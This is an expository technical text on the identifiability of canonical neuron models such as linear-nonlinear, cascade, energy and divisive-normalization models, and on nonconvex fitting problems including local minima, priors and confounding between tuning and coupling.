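# Identifiability and nonconvex fitting of canonical nonlinear neuron models

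## What it means to identify a neuron model

System identification means inferring a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. In sensory neuroscience, the system is usually a single neuron. An experimenter presents a long series of stimuli, records the cell's spikes, and fits an equation that turns the stimuli into the responses. Researchers do much the same with single elements of trained neural networks. Either one is a *unit*, something that takes in a stimulus and returns a response. A model of a unit is *identifiable* if the input-output data determine its parameters uniquely, up to trivial changes such as renumbering its parts. Several standard neuron models lack this property or have it only under certain stimuli. For most of them, the fitting procedure can also stop at a wrong answer when a better one exists.

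### The task and four models

Suppose an experimenter shows 10,000 images of 20 by 20 pixels to a retina and counts the spikes that one ganglion cell (an output neuron of the retina) fires after each. Each image is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $d = 400$ numbers, and each count is a number $y$. *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification* (Wu, Deniz and colleagues, 2018) treats the task as inferring a function $y = f(\mathbf{x})$ from such pairs. For any finite data set, many functions fit perfectly, so an investigator has to assume a model class (the functions under consideration), a noise distribution (how responses scatter around the prediction) and a prior (which functions in the class are plausible before seeing the data). A *reduced model* is a deliberately small model class with few stages.

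The simplest in common use is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

$$\hat r(\mathbf{x}) = g(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted response, $\mathbf{k}$ is a filter with one weight per pixel, $\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is the weighted sum of the pixels, and $g$ is a fixed output curve, such as one that returns zero below a threshold. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) states that the filter in the retina often has a centre of one sign and a surround of the other, and that LN models fail to generalize to natural scenes.

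A two-stage cascade puts a layer of LN subunits in front of a second LN stage:

$$\hat r(\mathbf{x}) = g\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, h_j(\mathbf{k}_j^{\top}\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

The model has $m$ subunits. Subunit $j$ has a filter $\mathbf{k}_j$, a nonlinearity $h_j$, and a weight $w_j$ on its output in the sum, and $g$ is the final output curve. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) fitted a model of this form to salamander ganglion cells. The subunits represented bipolar cells, the neurons that carry signals from the photoreceptors to the ganglion cells.

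The energy model squares the outputs of its filters before it adds them:

$$\hat r(\mathbf{x}) = g\big((\mathbf{k}_1^{\top}\mathbf{x})^2 + (\mathbf{k}_2^{\top}\mathbf{x})^2\big)$$

The filters $\mathbf{k}_1$ and $\mathbf{k}_2$ form a quadrature pair, which means they are striped patterns with the same orientation and spacing, a quarter of a cycle apart. The sum of squares hardly changes when a grating slides sideways, so the model suits complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an oriented edge anywhere within a region. *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses* (Rajan and Bialek, 2013) uses the general quadratic form $\mathbf{x}^{\top}Q\,\mathbf{x}$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. The quadrature pair is the case $Q = \mathbf{k}_1\mathbf{k}_1^{\top} + \mathbf{k}_2\mathbf{k}_2^{\top}$. For the 400-pixel images, a general $Q$ has 80,200 free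 entries, compared with 800 filter weights for the pair.

Divisive normalization makes the response of unit $i$ depend on its neighbours:

$$\hat r_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\gamma\,\lfloor s_i\rfloor^{n}}{\sigma^{n} + \sum_j p_{ij}\lfloor s_j\rfloor^{n}}, \qquad s_i = \mathbf{k}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

The drive $s_i$ is the output of the unit's own filter $\mathbf{k}_i$, and the brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ set negative values to zero. The exponent is $n$, $\gamma$ scales the whole response, and $p_{ij}$ is the weight of unit $j$ in the pool that divides unit $i$. The semisaturation constant $\sigma$ determines how strong the drive must be before the response levels off. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* gives the version with an unweighted sum. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* adds the pool weights and the brackets,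 and puts the exponent in primary visual cortex at about 2. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* cites an experimental value of about 0.1 for $\sigma$ in the same area, with drives scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Function, parameters and mechanism

A good fit of any of these formulas may mean that $\hat r$ matches the unit's true input-output function. It may also mean that the fitted filters, weights and constants equal those of the process that generated the data. Finally, it may mean that those parameters correspond to parts of the real system, such as cells and synapses. A fit can meet the earlier of these conditions without meeting the later ones.

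If a cascade's subunits are linear, so that $h_j(u) = u$, the inner sum becomes $(\sum_j w_j\mathbf{k}_j)^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, which contains a single combined filter. Infinitely many sets of subunit filters produce that combined filter, so a model can compute exactly the right function with the wrong individual filters. Parameter settings that give the same response to every stimulus under consideration are *equivalent parameterizations*. Some are harmless, such as those produced by doubling a filter and stretching its nonlinearity by the same factor. Maheswaranathan and colleagues remove that freedom by holding every subunit filter at unit length. The ambiguity with linear subunits is worse because it leaves undetermined the individual filters that an investigator would want to interpret as separate cells. Virgili and Marre describe the same problem on a larger scale in deep networks fitted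 to the retina, where many different internal components yield equal predictions and a plausible explanation of the response to a missing flash turned out to be misleading.

Parameters can also be well determined without corresponding to any part of the mechanism. White noise stimuli can determine the filter of an LN model quite precisely. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues explain that a ganglion cell's filter combines the photoreceptors' response to light, the bipolar and amacrine pathways, and the summation at the ganglion cell itself, so no single cell has that filter. They wanted a model whose parts map one-to-one onto cells. To argue for such a mapping, they compared the fitted subunits with direct recordings from bipolar cells, evidence the ganglion cell's own responses could not have supplied.

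A connectome, the map of an animal's synaptic connections, is also not enough on its own to identify a model. *FlyHack* (2026) tested explanations of a model of fly vision whose connections follow the fly's connectome. The circuits that met the paper's criterion still varied between separately trained versions of the model and with the way circuits were represented. The paper concludes that the connectome makes rival claims concrete enough to test, but this does not show that any of them is true.

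Even the function can be identified only over the range of inputs tested. If every stimulus in an experiment keeps $\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ above the threshold of a rectifier, a straight line fits the data equally well. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) states that its theorem guarantees predictions of responses to electrical stimulation only over the range of inputs present in the data.

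### Structural and practical identifiability

*Structural identifiability* is whether unlimited noise-free data would determine a model's parameters uniquely, given its formula and the permitted stimuli. A model is structurally identifiable if $\hat r(\mathbf{x};\theta) = \hat r(\mathbf{x};\theta')$ for all permitted $\mathbf{x}$ implies $\theta = \theta'$, where $\theta$ is the list of parameters. Wanika, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis in bioengineering*, illustrate the possibilities with three one-line models in which $y$ is measured. If $y = 2a$, there is one solution for $a$. If $y = 2a^2$, there are two, one positive and one negative, so $a is only locally identifiable, meaning unique within a small neighbourhood. If $y = a + b$, infinitely many pairs of $a$ and $b$ fit. The squared filter outputs of an energy model have the same sign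 ambiguity as the second example, since $\mathbf{k}$ and $-\mathbf{k}$ give the same squared output.

A model's parameters are *practically identifiable* if the finite, noisy data actually collected determine them to a useful precision. An LN filter may be structurally identifiable, yet its estimate may still be noise if the experimenter has 400 weights to estimate and 300 spikes. Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, note that the field has no agreed mathematical definition of practical identifiability. They propose one based on fitting a model to data, and prove from it that all the parameters are practically identifiable if and only if the Fisher information matrix is invertible. They compute this matrix as $S^{\top}S$, where each entry of $S$ is the sensitivity of one predicted data point to a small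 change in one parameter. Each zero eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of parameters that can shift slightly without changing any prediction at the measured points, to first order.

One of Wang and Hao's examples is the Hill function, $V x^n/(K^n + x^n)$. The normalization formula takes this form when a unit is alone in its pool with weight 1, with $V$ in place of $\gamma$ and $K$ in place of $\sigma$. On synthetic data, the maximum $V$ and the half-saturation point $K$ were identifiable, but the exponent $n$ was not, because changes in $n$ mostly affect the curve near its inflection point. This result depends on their threshold, which counts any eigenvalue below $10^{-4}$ as zero. It also depends on which inputs are measured, and their algorithm found input values at which all three parameters become identifiable.

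The Fisher matrix describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one fitted solution, whereas a *profile likelihood* covers a wider range of parameter values. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others at each value, and plots the best fit obtained. If the fit gets clearly worse in both directions, the parameter has a finite confidence interval. In the model $y = a + b$ the plot is flat, because $b$ can offset any change in $a$. *Driving the Model to Its Limit* defines a non-identifiable parameter as one whose interval is unbounded on at least one side. The method takes a lot of computation because every point requires a full refit, and each refit can fail to find the best fit.

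Collecting more data of the same kind helps only with noise. In simulations of dynamic systems, *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) found that combining experiments with different starting conditions or perturbations improved identifiability more than lengthening a single recording did. The simulated systems were not neurons, but one would expect the same result for neurons.

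### Loss, regularization and restarts

A *loss function* measures how poorly a model fits the data, and the fitting procedure reduces it. The usual one is squared error, $L(\theta) = \sum_i (y_i - \hat r(\mathbf{x}_i;\theta))^2$, which Wu and colleagues derive from the assumption of Gaussian noise. *Regularization* adds a penalty that favours some parameter values over others; the ridge penalty $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert^2$, for example, favours small filters. In their framework, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior, and its influence fades as data accumulate. This holds only for parameters that the data constrain. If $y = a + b$ and the measured value of $y$ is 4, a small ridge penalty pulls the answer to about $a = b = 2$ however often one repeats the measurement, although $a = 1$, $b = 3$ fits equally well.

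A simulation in *Identifying interactions across brain areas while accounting for individual-neuron dynamics* (2025) shows that a model can predict a neuron's firing rate well and still be wrong about what drives it. The model splits the log firing rate into the neuron's own dynamics and the influence of other neurons, and the paper's standard fit keeps the own-dynamics part smooth. For a demonstration, the paper loosened the fit by lowering the penalty weight from 1,000 to 0, raising the number of basis curves from 10 to 50, and making other changes. The predicted total still matched the simulated truth closely, but the split was wrong because the own-dynamics part had absorbed the influence of the other neurons.

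A loss is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph; $(3-a)^2$ is an example. Small downhill steps on a convex loss cannot get stuck at an answer worse than the best one. Fitting the filter of an LN model is a convex problem when the output curve is fixed and has a suitable shape. A convex loss can still have more than one best answer. For example, every point on the line $a+b=4$ minimizes the convex loss $(4-a-b)^2$.

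Cascade models generally have nonconvex losses because their subunits can be swapped without changing the fit. If two subunits have the same nonlinearity and weight, and the filters $(\mathbf{k}_1,\mathbf{k}_2)$ give the best fit, then $(\mathbf{k}_2,\mathbf{k}_1)$ fits equally well. With a convex loss, giving both subunits the average of the two filters would also fit equally well, but in general it does not. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, list local minima and plateaus among the reasons why layered networks are hard to identify from recordings. A *local optimum* is a setting that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. For example, the loss $(\theta^2-1)^2 + 0.3\,\theta$ has two minima, a better one near $\theta = -1.04$ and a worse one near $\theta = 0.96$. Descent in small steps ends at the worse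 minimum if it starts above about $\theta = 0.075$.

The standard check is to restart the fit from many random initial values. With starting points spread evenly between $-2$ and $2$, about 48% of the runs in this example would end at the worse minimum, and their higher final loss would reveal it. Restarts that reach the same loss with different parameters suggest equivalent parameterizations, which may differ only trivially. For example, five interchangeable subunits can appear in 120 orders, so an analyst has to match them up before comparing runs.

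Agreement among restarts is weaker evidence than it looks. If only 1% of starting points lead to the best answer, fifty restarts will all miss it about 60% of the time. The fitting procedure can also produce agreement. In the example of $y = a + b$ without any penalty, gradient descent always changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so every run that starts near zero ends near $a = b = 2$, even though the data don't determine the individual values. Restarts also search only one model class, so they cannot reveal a different kind of model that fits equally well.

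Identification also depends on how close a match counts as success. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for small sets of neurons that suffice for a task in a model with known wiring. Searches from two random seeds ended at sets of 148 and 149 neurons that lacked a cell the paper's main circuit needs. At an error tolerance of 0.05, both sets failed and the main circuit was the only minimal circuit found, but at 0.10 there were at least three minimal circuits.

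### Held-out prediction and the noise ceiling

*Held-out prediction* is accuracy on data that played no part in the fit, such as 2,000 images set aside from 10,000 while the model is fitted on the other 8,000. It guards against overfitting, and analysts use it to set the strength of a penalty or the number of subunits. No model can predict a real neuron perfectly, because the neuron's response varies across repeats of the same stimulus. If the true function has variance $V$ across the test stimuli, each trial adds independent noise of variance $N$, and the experimenter averages $m$ repeats, then even the true function explains only a fraction $V/(V + N/m)$ of the variance in the averaged responses. This fraction is the *noise ceiling*. With $V = N$, it is 0.5 for single trials and 0.8 for averages of four, so a model that explains 45% of the variance is close to the ceiling on single trials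 but well below it on the averages.

A score at the ceiling supports a claim about a model's input-output function for stimuli like those in the test. Equivalent parameterizations score identically by definition, and models that behave similarly on the test stimuli can make different predictions on others. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) simulated the visual and motor circuit of a larval zebrafish, so they could compare fitted models with the true circuit. They simulated its responses to four patterns of visual motion and ran an automated search for models that predict its activity. The best unconstrained model was nearly perfect on unseen stretches of the three patterns used for fitting, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth. Its internal connections were also wrong, with one population relying on connections among its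 own cells where the true circuit has input from an earlier stage.

### A recorded neuron and a unit of a trained network

Lueckmann and colleagues could make that check because they had the circuit. An experimenter studying a living neuron has a noisy output, a short recording (40 minutes of white noise for the salamander cells) and little knowledge of the wiring. The neuron may also adapt during the experiment, so the stimuli can change the function under study. Inputs from elsewhere in the brain go unrecorded, which can make a correct model predict poorly. When Lueckmann and colleagues withheld the visual input from their simulated fish, the true circuit model predicted worse than a naive baseline that forecast an unchanging average, so anyone choosing by prediction error would have rejected the correct model.

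A unit of a trained network has few of these problems. It usually returns the same response to the same stimulus, which puts its noise ceiling at 1. An investigator can query it millions of times with any stimulus and read all its incoming weights. This allows a *ground-truth test*, in which the investigator fits the reduced model from stimuli and responses alone, as if the unit were a neuron, and then compares the result with the actual weights. The investigator can also add noise or limit the stimuli separately to find out which limitation causes a failure, which no recording allows. The test is more useful for ruling out methods than for validating them. A method that recovers the wrong filters from a noiseless unit with unlimited queries is unlikely to do better on a neuron, but one that succeeds may still fail there because of adaptation, unrecorded inputs and a mechanism that may not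 resemble the network's.

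## The linear-nonlinear model with one filter

The LN model with one filter is the easiest standard neuron model to identify. Its only general ambiguity is harmless, the fitting objective has a single peak for some output curves, and with the right stimuli an experimenter can estimate the filter by simple averaging. Natural stimuli, saturating responses and unrecorded inputs can each remove one of these advantages.

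### Scale, gain and bias

Multiply the filter $\mathbf{k}$ by any positive number $a$, and stretch the output curve horizontally by the same factor, so that $g(u)$ becomes $g(u/a)$. The response to every stimulus stays the same:

$$g\big((a\mathbf{k})^{\top}\mathbf{x}/a\big) = g(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

Therefore, no experiment can separate the length of the filter from the horizontal scale of the curve. A negative $a$ also leaves the model's predictions unchanged, because it reverses the filter and mirrors the curve. Fixing the filter at unit length leaves two unknowns, a direction in stimulus space and a curve along it. If the stimuli cover all directions and the curve is not flat, unlimited data determine both, up to the sign.

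Choosing a formula for the curve can create a different ambiguity. With an exponential curve, $A\exp(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b) = (Ae^{b})\exp(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$, so a gain $A$ of 2 with a bias $b$ of 0 gives the same model as a gain of 1 with a bias of about 0.69. The data determine only the product $Ae^{b}$, although they now do determine the filter's length. With a rectified power, $A\lfloor\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}\rfloor^{n}$, the data cannot separate the filter's length from the gain, because doubling the filter has the same effect as multiplying $A$ by $2^{n}$. These ambiguities don't affect predictions, but the gains of two cells can be compared only if both fits follow the same convention. Weights in two successive layers can trade off in a similar way.

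### The spike-triggered average

The *spike-triggered average* is the mean of the stimuli that preceded spikes, minus the mean of all the stimuli. Suppose the stimuli are Gaussian white noise, in which every pixel is an independent draw from the same bell curve with mean zero and variance 1. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the filter scaled to unit length, and split each stimulus into a part along the filter and a remainder at right angles to it:

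$$\mathbf{x} = u\,\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{x}_{\perp}, \qquad u = \mathbf{e}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

For Gaussian white noise, $\mathbf{x}_{\perp}$ is independent of $u$ and has mean zero. The cell's firing depends on $u$ alone, so a spike carries no information about $\mathbf{x}_{\perp}$, which still averages to zero. What remains is

$$E[\mathbf{x}\mid\text{spike}] = E[u\mid\text{spike}]\;\mathbf{e}$$

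The average points along the filter for any output curve. The curve affects only the average's length, which is 0.80 if the cell fires whenever $u$ exceeds 0 and 2.37 if the threshold is 2. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) gives the same argument from symmetry and checks it on 120,000 simulated samples, where the average had a correlation of 0.990 with the true filter.

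The factor $E[u\mid\text{spike}]$ is zero if the output curve is symmetric. A cell that responds to $u^2$ fires equally to a stimulus and its negative, so the two cancel in the average. In Dehghani's simulation of such a cell, the correlation fell to 0.061, although the cell was just as selective as before. The covariance of the same stimuli still revealed the filter.

Correlated stimuli distort the average. If they are Gaussian with covariance matrix $C$, the average is proportional to $C\mathbf{k}$ rather than to $\mathbf{k}$. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have correlation 0.8 and the neuron uses only the first, then $\mathbf{k}=(1,0)$, but the average is proportional to $(1, 0.8)$ because the second pixel tends to be bright when the first one is. Multiplying the average by $C^{-1}$ restores $(1,0)$.

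This correction is not enough for natural images, which are far from Gaussian. Suppose each of two pixels independently takes the value $+1$ or $-1$, so that the pixels are uncorrelated, and a neuron with filter $(2,1)$ responds with the rectified square of its drive. The stimulus $(1,1)$ gives a mean count of 9 spikes, $(1,-1)$ gives 1, and the other two stimuli give none. The spike-triggered average is

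$$\frac{9\,(1,1) + 1\,(1,-1)}{10} = (1,\;0.8)$$

The true weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.5, and more data will not bring the average closer to them. The responses still determine the filter, because an investigator who knows the curve can take the square roots, 3 and 1, and solve $k_1+k_2=3$ and $k_1-k_2=1$.

*Convergence Properties of Some Spike-Triggered Analysis Techniques* (Paninski, 2002) derives exact convergence rates for the spike-triggered average. Because the average converges only under such extra conditions, the paper also proposes a more general estimator. *Comparison of objective functions for estimating linear-nonlinear models* (Sharpee, 2008) measures the error when these conditions fail, using a simulated simple cell, a neuron of the visual cortex that responds to stripes of one orientation at one position. The cell fired about 50,000 spikes in response to stimuli from natural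 scenes. After the average was multiplied by $C^{-1}$, the dot product between the estimated and true filters was only 0.25, where both filters have unit length and 1 is a perfect match.

### A likelihood with one peak

Maximum likelihood replaces averaging with a search for the filter that makes the recorded spikes most probable. If the cell fires at random with rate $g(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$ (a Poisson process), the log-likelihood in time bins of width $\Delta$ is, up to a constant,

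$$\ell(\mathbf{k}) = \sum_{\text{spikes}} \log g(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i) \;-\; \Delta\sum_{\text{all bins}} g(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_t)$$

Paninski (2004), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of cascade point-process neural encoding models*, proved that if $g$ is convex and $\log g$ is concave, every local maximum of this function is global, whatever the data. The first sum is concave in $\mathbf{k}$ because $\log g$ is concave, and the second term is concave because $g$ is convex and has a minus sign in front of it. Their total is therefore concave, so maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing a convex loss.

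The exponential meets the condition, and so does a rectified power $\lfloor u\rfloor^{n}$ with $n\geq 1$. Any curve that meets it must rise wherever it is positive, and must eventually grow at least linearly and at most exponentially. This rules out sigmoids, which level off, and symmetric curves such as the square, for which $\mathbf{k}$ and $-\mathbf{k}$ are equally likely, so the likelihood has at least two peaks. Paninski points out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an excluded curve may still give a single peak on a particular data set.

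The guarantee also requires fixing the shape of the curve in advance. Paninski's extension of the condition to the curve's own parameters leaves only one of them free, an offset $b$ in $g(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b)$. The guarantee therefore no longer applies when the exponent of a rectified power is fitted together with the filter.

Nobody knows a neuron's true curve beforehand, but Paninski showed that the fitted filter converges to the right direction even if the assumed curve is wrong, provided that the spike-triggered average is not zero and the stimulus distribution is elliptically symmetric. Such a distribution, for example any Gaussian, has constant probability density on ellipsoids around its mean. For other stimuli, Sharpee notes that a wrong curve causes systematic errors in the filter, which grow as the stimuli depart further from a Gaussian. An exponential model fitted to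 responses to natural images can therefore have a concave likelihood that peaks at the wrong filter, and every restart will converge to that filter.

### Local minima of a single unit

Fitting the same model by squared error can be much harder. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1996) shows that for one unit with the logistic sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-u})$ as its output curve, $d$ weights and $n$ examples, the squared error can have $\lfloor n/d\rfloor^{d}$ local minima. A case plotted in the paper, with two weights and ten examples, has 25. With 400 weights and 800 examples, the formula gives $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$.

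One case from Auer and colleagues has a single weight $w$ and two examples, an input of 10 with target output 0.55 and an input of 0.7 with target 0.25. The error has one minimum near $w = 0.01$, where it is about 0.06, and another near $w = -1.57$, where it is about 0.30. At the worse minimum, the first input puts the unit so far into the flat part of the sigmoid that small changes in $w$ leave that example's error almost unchanged, so the second example alone determines where the minimum lies. They extend the construction to many weights by giving each example a single nonzero input. The total error is then a sum of one-weight errors, so every combination of one-weight minima is a minimum of the total error.

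The unit can have local minima worse than the global one only when no setting of the weights fits all the examples exactly, and recordings from a noisy neuron never allow an exact fit. However, stimuli that light one pixel at a time are unlike both white noise and natural images, and Auer and colleagues leave open whether natural data can produce exponentially many minima.

*On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) extends the result to a rectified linear unit, whose output is $\max(0,u)$. In its construction, each of the $d$ weights has one good and one bad minimum, so there are $2^{d}$ minima, and the chance of starting in a suboptimal basin approaches 1 exponentially fast as $d$ grows. If half of the starting values for each weight led to its good minimum, about one random start in a million would reach the best minimum with 20 weights.

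The rectified line also satisfies Paninski's condition, so the same unit can have one peak under the Poisson likelihood and exponentially many minima under squared error. The logistic curve fails that condition, but its fitting problem is convex under the entropic loss, $-y\log\hat r-(1-y)\log(1-\hat r)$, where $y$ is 1 if the bin contains a spike and 0 if it doesn't. This loss is the negative log-likelihood for bins that hold at most one spike. Auer and colleagues construct a matching loss of this kind for every increasing, differentiable curve. An analyst who knows the curve can therefore avoid the local minima by changing the loss, although the matching loss may not suit the neuron's noise.

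### Maximally informative dimensions

The method of *maximally informative dimensions* requires neither Gaussian stimuli nor an assumed curve. It looks for the direction $\mathbf{v}$ along which the stimuli that led to spikes differ most from the stimuli in general. For each candidate direction, the analyst makes two histograms of the projection $u = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, one for all stimuli and one for those followed by a spike, and computes the information

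$$I(\mathbf{v}) = \int P_{\mathbf{v}}(u\mid\text{spike})\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathbf{v}}(u\mid\text{spike})}{P_{\mathbf{v}}(u)}\,du$$

If the two histograms are identical, $I$ is zero. Once the search has found the best direction, the ratio of the histograms gives the output curve. Sharpee obtained an overlap of 0.98 on the simulated cell for which the corrected average gave 0.25.

The drawback is that maximizing the information is a nonconvex problem. The information is the same for $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$, but it is zero at their midpoint, the zero vector, so the function cannot be concave. It also stays constant when $\mathbf{v}$ is lengthened, which is the scale ambiguity again. With unlimited data, the gradient is zero at the true filter, but it can also be zero in other directions. The algorithms that Sharpee cites combine gradient ascent with simulated annealing, a random search that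 sometimes accepts a worse value in order to leave a local optimum. These algorithms have no guarantee comparable to Paninski's.

Sharpee also proved that least-squares fitting of an LN model with an unrestricted curve belongs to the same family as information maximization. Least-squares fitting reached an overlap of 0.98 on the same cell. For both methods, the expected difference between the overlap and 1 is inversely proportional to the number of spikes. Information maximization has the smallest error in the family when there are many spikes.

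### How many samples a filter needs

The amount of data is easiest to calculate for a linear response, $y = \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ plus noise of variance $s^2$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose $N$ rows are the stimuli. The least-squares estimate $\hat{\mathbf{k}}$ has error covariance $s^2(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$, and for Gaussian white stimuli with unit variance the average of $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$ is the identity matrix divided by $N-d-1$. Adding up the error over all $d$ weights gives

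$$E\lVert\hat{\mathbf{k}}-\mathbf{k}\rVert^{2} = \frac{s^{2}d}{N-d-1}$$

For the same 400-pixel images, a filter of unit length and $s=1$ give the signal and noise equal variance. With 800 samples, the expected squared error is about 1, as large as the filter's squared length. The error falls to 0.1 with about 4,400 samples and to 0.04 with 10,000. A filter with an error of 0.1 would explain 45% of the variance on single trials, compared with a maximum of 50%.

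A neuron with a high threshold does not spike on most frames, so collecting many spikes takes a long recording. Sharpee's simulated cell fired on about one frame in twenty, so 50,000 spikes required about a million frames, or more than four hours of recording at 60 frames a second.

The formula also assumes that the stimuli vary equally in every direction. If the stimuli are still Gaussian but their variance along some direction is $v$ instead of 1, the squared error of the filter along that direction is $s^2/\big(v(N-d-1)\big)$. Natural images vary much more in coarse patterns than in fine detail. Along a fine pattern with one hundredth of the variance, estimating the filter takes about 400,000 samples to reach the precision that 4,400 give at full variance. Multiplying the spike-triggered average by $C^{-1}$ divides each direction by its stimulus variance, so it magnifies the noise most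 where the stimuli varied least. This explains why the corrected average in Sharpee's simulation was so noisy.

### What ridge and smoothness priors fill in

A ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ controls that noise by multiplying the least-squares value in each direction by approximately

$$\frac{Nv}{Nv+\lambda}$$

The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights, which Wu and colleagues describe as the most common choice. If each weight has prior variance 1/400, so that a typical filter has unit length, then $\lambda = 400$ for noise of variance 1. With 4,400 samples, the penalized estimate keeps 92% of its unpenalized value in a direction with $v=1$, but only 10% in a direction with $v=0.01$. In directions where the stimuli do not vary, the estimate is zero for any neuron.

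A smoothness prior penalizes differences between neighbouring weights. Suppose three pixels lie in a row, the middle one stays constant throughout the experiment, and the fitted outer weights are 1 and 0.6. A weak ridge penalty sets the middle weight to 0, whereas a weak smoothness penalty sets it to 0.8, the average of its neighbours. Once the offset absorbs a constant difference, the two filters predict the same response to every stimulus in the experiment, so only stimuli that vary the middle pixel can distinguish them.

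Priors can therefore make a neuron appear to have properties it lacks. In Sharpee's simulation, discarding the directions with the least stimulus variance, with the cutoff chosen on a held-out quarter of the data, raised the corrected average's overlap with the true filter from 0.25 to 0.8. Sharpee warns that such estimates can still deviate systematically from the true filter, and that the preferred stripe spacing is more vulnerable to this error than the preferred orientation. If a cell appears to prefer broad stripes under natural images, part of that preference may be an artifact of the missing fine detail.

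### Tuning or coupling

A recorded neuron also receives input from other neurons. Many models therefore add a *coupling* term, which predicts a neuron's activity from that of its recorded neighbours, to the *tuning* term, which depends on the stimulus. Earlier studies found that tuning shrank sharply once coupling entered the model, and they concluded that neighbours drive a neuron more than the stimulus does. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning and functional coupling*, show that the fitting procedure alone can produce this pattern. Their model is linear and includes an input $z$ that the experimenter does not record. With a single stimulus variable $x$ and a single neighbour $y_2$, it is

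$$y_1 = a\,y_2 + b\,x + c\,z + \text{noise}, \qquad y_2 = x + z + \text{noise}$$

Let $z$ and the noise in $y_2$ both have variance 1. Suppose the neighbour has no influence on the target neuron ($a=0$), $b=1$, $c=1$, and the target's own noise has variance 1. The parameters $a=0.5$, $b=0.5$, $c=0$ with a noise variance of 1.5 give the same distribution of responses to every stimulus. In both cases, $y_1$ has mean $x$ and variance 2, and its covariance with $y_2$ is 1. A continuous family of equally good solutions connects the two, with tuning decreasing as coupling increases.

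Sachdeva and colleagues simulated data from known parameters and fitted the full model from 30 random starts with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the unrecorded input and updating the parameters. The fits agreed closely with one another instead of scattering along such a family, but the couplings were too large and the tuning parameters too small in magnitude. Even starting points spread evenly along one family led to nearly the same answer, close to where the target's own noise variance is largest. In the two-neuron example, that is the rival with coupling 0.5 and tuning 0.5. As in the earlier example of two parameters known only by their sum, the agreement came from the algorithm and not from the data, so an analyst who relied on scatter between fits to detect the problem would miss it.

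They propose deciding which coupling and tuning parameters are exactly zero before estimating the others. They prove that this makes the remaining parameters identifiable if there are at least as many zeros as unrecorded inputs and a certain matrix has full rank. In the example, knowing that $a=0$ leaves only the true solution. In larger simulations, using the correct list of zeros cut the errors by an order of magnitude, and using a list inferred from the data cut them by somewhat less. A penalty that pulled parameters towards zero during the fit did not remove the errors. The method therefore depends on real couplings being sparse and on the analyst finding the right zeros.

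Sachdeva and colleagues then applied the method to 106 units in monkey visual cortex and 128 electrode channels in rat auditory cortex. In both data sets, tuning grew relative to coupling, though coupling still accounted for most of the modelled variation. The coupling values also grew, contrary to the simulations. The researchers attribute this difference to the mixture of positive and negative correlations in real recordings. Nobody knows the true couplings in these animals, so the larger tuning estimates may be closer to the truth without being correct. Stimulating a neighbour directly would be a stronger test. In the two-neuron example, raising $y_2$ by one unit while holding the stimulus fixed would raise $y_1$ by half a unit on average if the rival were right, and not at all if the coupling were zero.

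## A two-weight network whose parameters trade off

An LN unit with an extra weight on its output is the smallest network with two layers of weights. DiMattina and Zhang use one to show that the choice of stimuli can decide whether an experimenter can recover a network's weights. The stimulus is a single number $x$, and the response is

$$\hat r(x) = v\,g(wx)$$

Here $w$ is the weight from the stimulus to a hidden unit, $g$ is that unit's output curve, and $v$ is the weight on its output. The experimenter knows $g$ but does not record the hidden unit's activity, and wants to find $w$ and $v$ from noisy responses.

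### A continuous family of answers

Suppose the stimuli drive the hidden unit only over a range in which its output curve is close to a power law, $g(u) = Au^{\alpha}$. Then

$$v\,g(wx) = A\,(v\,w^{\alpha})\,x^{\alpha}$$

The response depends on the two weights only through $vw^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, the pairs $w=1$, $v=4$ and $w=2$, $v=1$ both give $4Ax^2$, and every other pair on the curve $vw^2=4$ fits equally well. DiMattina and Zhang call this *continuous parameter confounding*. The weights can change continuously along the curve without worsening the fit, whereas swapping two subunits gives only a few separate solutions.

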